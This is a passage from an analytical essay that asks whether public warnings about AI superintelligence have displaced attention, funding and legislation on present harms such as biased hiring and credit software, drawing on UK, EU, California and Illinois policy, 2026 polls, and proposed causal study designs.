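Separation is also different from displacement, since two fields can ignore each other while both grow, and a field can lose people to another it works with closely. Roytburg and Miller mention the distraction argument as one cause of the divide but do not test it. Their data could help test it by showing how many researchers who published only on ethics in 2020 and 2021 had switched to safety by 2025, compared with how many had switched the other way. This comparison would still miss students who started in safety but might otherwise have studied discrimination.

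On funding, Grunewald's review covers grants to a few organisations that work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, which raised its annual support from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose over the same period from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say when they would spend it.

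These grants rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they are weak evidence about subtler effects. Foundations take months to decide, so they may have settled the grants of August 2023 before the warnings had much influence. The donors were also already committed to this kind of work. Displacement would be more likely at a foundation that had not yet committed to either concern, or among new donors who became interested in AI after 2023.

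### What governments did

Displacement would matter most to people subject to automated decisions if it affected legislation. Under the test that Swoboda and colleagues applied, a change in law or policy in 2025 or 2026 counts as evidence of displacement only if talk of existential risk caused it, which is hard to show.

Britain is the clearest example of a government choosing between the two kinds of risk. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks, such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics could reasonably say that the government explicitly excluded bias and cited graver dangers as the reason.

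But most of the dangers on the new list involve people misusing AI, and few of them require a singularity. The government also wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with the Trump administration, which was hostile both to AI regulation and to work on bias. The minister might have dropped bias for those reasons, whatever he thought about superintelligence, and he dropped the word "safety" too. The practical loss is also uncertain, because the institute tests models and never had the power to help a rejected borrower, and Britain's discrimination laws stayed in force.

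The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if it assesses job applicants, borrowers or welfare claimants, and requires its developers to manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Meanwhile, the Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are already enforceable.

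This is the pattern that the distraction argument predicts, but there are at least three other explanations:

- European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply with the high-risk rules, whereas developers of general-purpose models already had a code of practice.
- Many companies lobbied for a delay. The high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses, including banks and manufacturers, and only a small number of companies build the largest models.
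- Officials feared that strict rules would leave Europe further behind the United States and China.

Under the EU AI Act's original timetable, duties for general-purpose models already began a year before most duties for high-risk systems. Postponing the high-risk duties widened that gap to 28 months. The first part of the Act to apply, in February 2025, banned certain present uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring.

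Fear of powerful models may still have played a part. Companies wanted relief from both the rules on the largest models and the rules on automated decisions such as credit scoring, but won a long postponement only of the second. Politicians may have been unwilling to appear lenient on the largest models while scientists were warning of catastrophe. Fear would then have made the rules on those models harder to lobby against than the rules on automated decisions, without anyone having stopped caring about credit scores. Minutes of the negotiations or interviews with participants could show whether this happened.

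California's record is mixed evidence that attention to future disasters displaces attention to present harms. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, objecting that its requirements were too broad. Those two decisions could suggest that he cared more about future disasters than about people losing their jobs to a program, but in September 2026 California banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Business groups had opposed the earlier bill and unions had supported it, so the outcome in both years may have depended on their influence and on how the bills were drafted. The new ban could achieve little if employers have a manager approve each dismissal without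 looking into it.

Illinois also has laws of both kinds. Chicago Crusader's *Outlaw AI's 'Jim Code' Now*, an editorial in a Black newspaper, describes a law of July 2026 that is the first in the country to require independent audits of AI. The audits begin in 2028, and the editorial complains that they will examine "only whether the machines might end the world". An older Illinois law forbids employers to use biased software in hiring and requires them to tell applicants when they use such software, but the newspaper considers it too weak. The new law did not replace the older one, so the better complaint is that legislators could have asked the auditors to look for bias as well.

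ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that companies can shape regulation without writing the rules if they influence which risks get attention and whose expertise counts. Grunewald found a possible example at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that other national and international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation. That division of labour was sensible if those bodies had enough time and authority, but the summit would have displaced attention to present harms if ministers had only one day for AI and spent it discussing extinction.

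### The warnings of autumn 2026

The surge of warnings that began in September 2026 is a useful test because it was sudden. Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 September. A day later, Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, described "a tsunami of media attention and anxious discussion", although he thinks nobody knows how to build a superintelligence. By 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development until the government had set safety rules.

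The warnings continued into November, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by calling a pause and a ban on superintelligence the "top priority in Congress".

Opinion polling has shown little sign that worry about extinction is replacing worry about everyday harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 percent of Americans concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53 percent also expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March, before the surge. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents.

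Other polls agree. An October survey by Ipsos asked Americans which possible effects of AI were a high risk, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the results:

| Possible effect of AI | Share who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73 percent |
| Loss of many jobs | 65 percent |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62 percent |
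| More economic inequality | 54 percent |
| Human extinction | 33 percent |

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers.

Ipsos found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of both extinction (40 percent to 24 percent) and growing inequality (66 percent to 36 percent). If people had a fixed supply of worry, groups that fear extinction more should fear other things less. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds that between 2023 and 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. So the increase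 came from the side of politics that is also more worried about inequality. These are group averages, though, and distrust of AI companies or of President Trump's policies might have raised both fears.

Hacking and job losses are closer to daily life than extinction, but this argument is mostly about other harms, such as biased credit scores. A person could worry about everything on the Ipsos list without having heard of a welfare agency's scoring rule. If the warnings had made people forget about such harms, the Ipsos questions would probably not have detected it.

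Some people used the warnings to draw attention to present harms. The *Crusader*'s editorial began with Coxon's resignation, supported the ban on superintelligence, and argued that Black Chicagoans could not wait because the software was "already in our medicine, our mortgages and our mug shots". It called on Congress to pass the AI Civil Rights Act. "Keep the fear," it advised. "Fix the address." Others thought the warnings were about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in response to Wang that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the real threat was "technofascists".

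The complaint in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists ignored critics may still be right. Outsiders can read a newspaper article that connects the two subjects, but they would not notice if an official who meant to investigate benefits software spent the month on superintelligence instead. Ansari's "top priority" could be a slogan or a real decision about what Congress does first. Counting the sponsors of the AI Civil Rights Act, and the hearings on automated decisions, before and after 9 September would be one way to check. The count would reveal little in the first months, because legislators draft most bills long before they vote on them. California's legislature, for instance, had passed the ban on AI-only firing by the end of its session on 31 August, before Coxon resigned.

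### What a causal study would need

To show displacement, a researcher has to estimate how much attention present harms would have received without the warnings about the singularity. Comparing coverage before and after the warnings is not enough. Suppose that 20 newspapers covered the warnings heavily and 20 others hardly mentioned them. The average number of stories about present harms then rises from 30 to 33 a month in the first group and from 30 to 36 in the second. The comparison suggests that the warnings reduced coverage of present harms in the first group by an average of three stories a month per paper, even though that coverage rose.

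That conclusion holds only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Newspapers that cover the warnings heavily may differ in other ways, for example by employing more technology reporters. The researcher could check whether the two groups changed similarly in earlier months, which would make the assumption more plausible without proving it.

The study would also need a change in attention to the singularity that progress in AI did not cause. A more powerful model leads to more warnings, but companies also use it in more places, where it does more harm and gives reporters more to write about. Coverage of the singularity and of present harms could then rise together even if each took some space from the other. The day a researcher resigns is a better starting point than the launch of a new model, because it has little to do with how many people a hiring program rejected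 that week.

Unrelated news is another source of variation in attention to the singularity. If a hurricane strikes on the day of a major warning, fewer people hear the warning. Researchers couldn't use this variation to study newspaper coverage, since the hurricane would also displace stories about biased software. But they could use it to study slower decisions, such as which inquiries a legislature opens over the following year, provided the hurricane didn't affect those decisions in some other way.

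To test whether AI safety has displaced other funding, a study would need data on rejected applications as well as grants. If a foundation began to fund AI safety and rejected more applications for work on discrimination than before, while similar foundations did not, that would be good evidence of displacement. The study would have to follow the foundations for several years, because many grants last three years or more.

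Researchers could test this with legislators by sending a briefing on superintelligence to a random half of the offices in Congress and, a month later, inviting every office to a meeting about automated welfare decisions. If 20 percent of offices would normally accept, researchers using all 535 voting members could reliably detect a fall to 10 percent among the briefed offices, but would probably miss a fall to 17 percent. Including the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States would make the smaller effect detectable.
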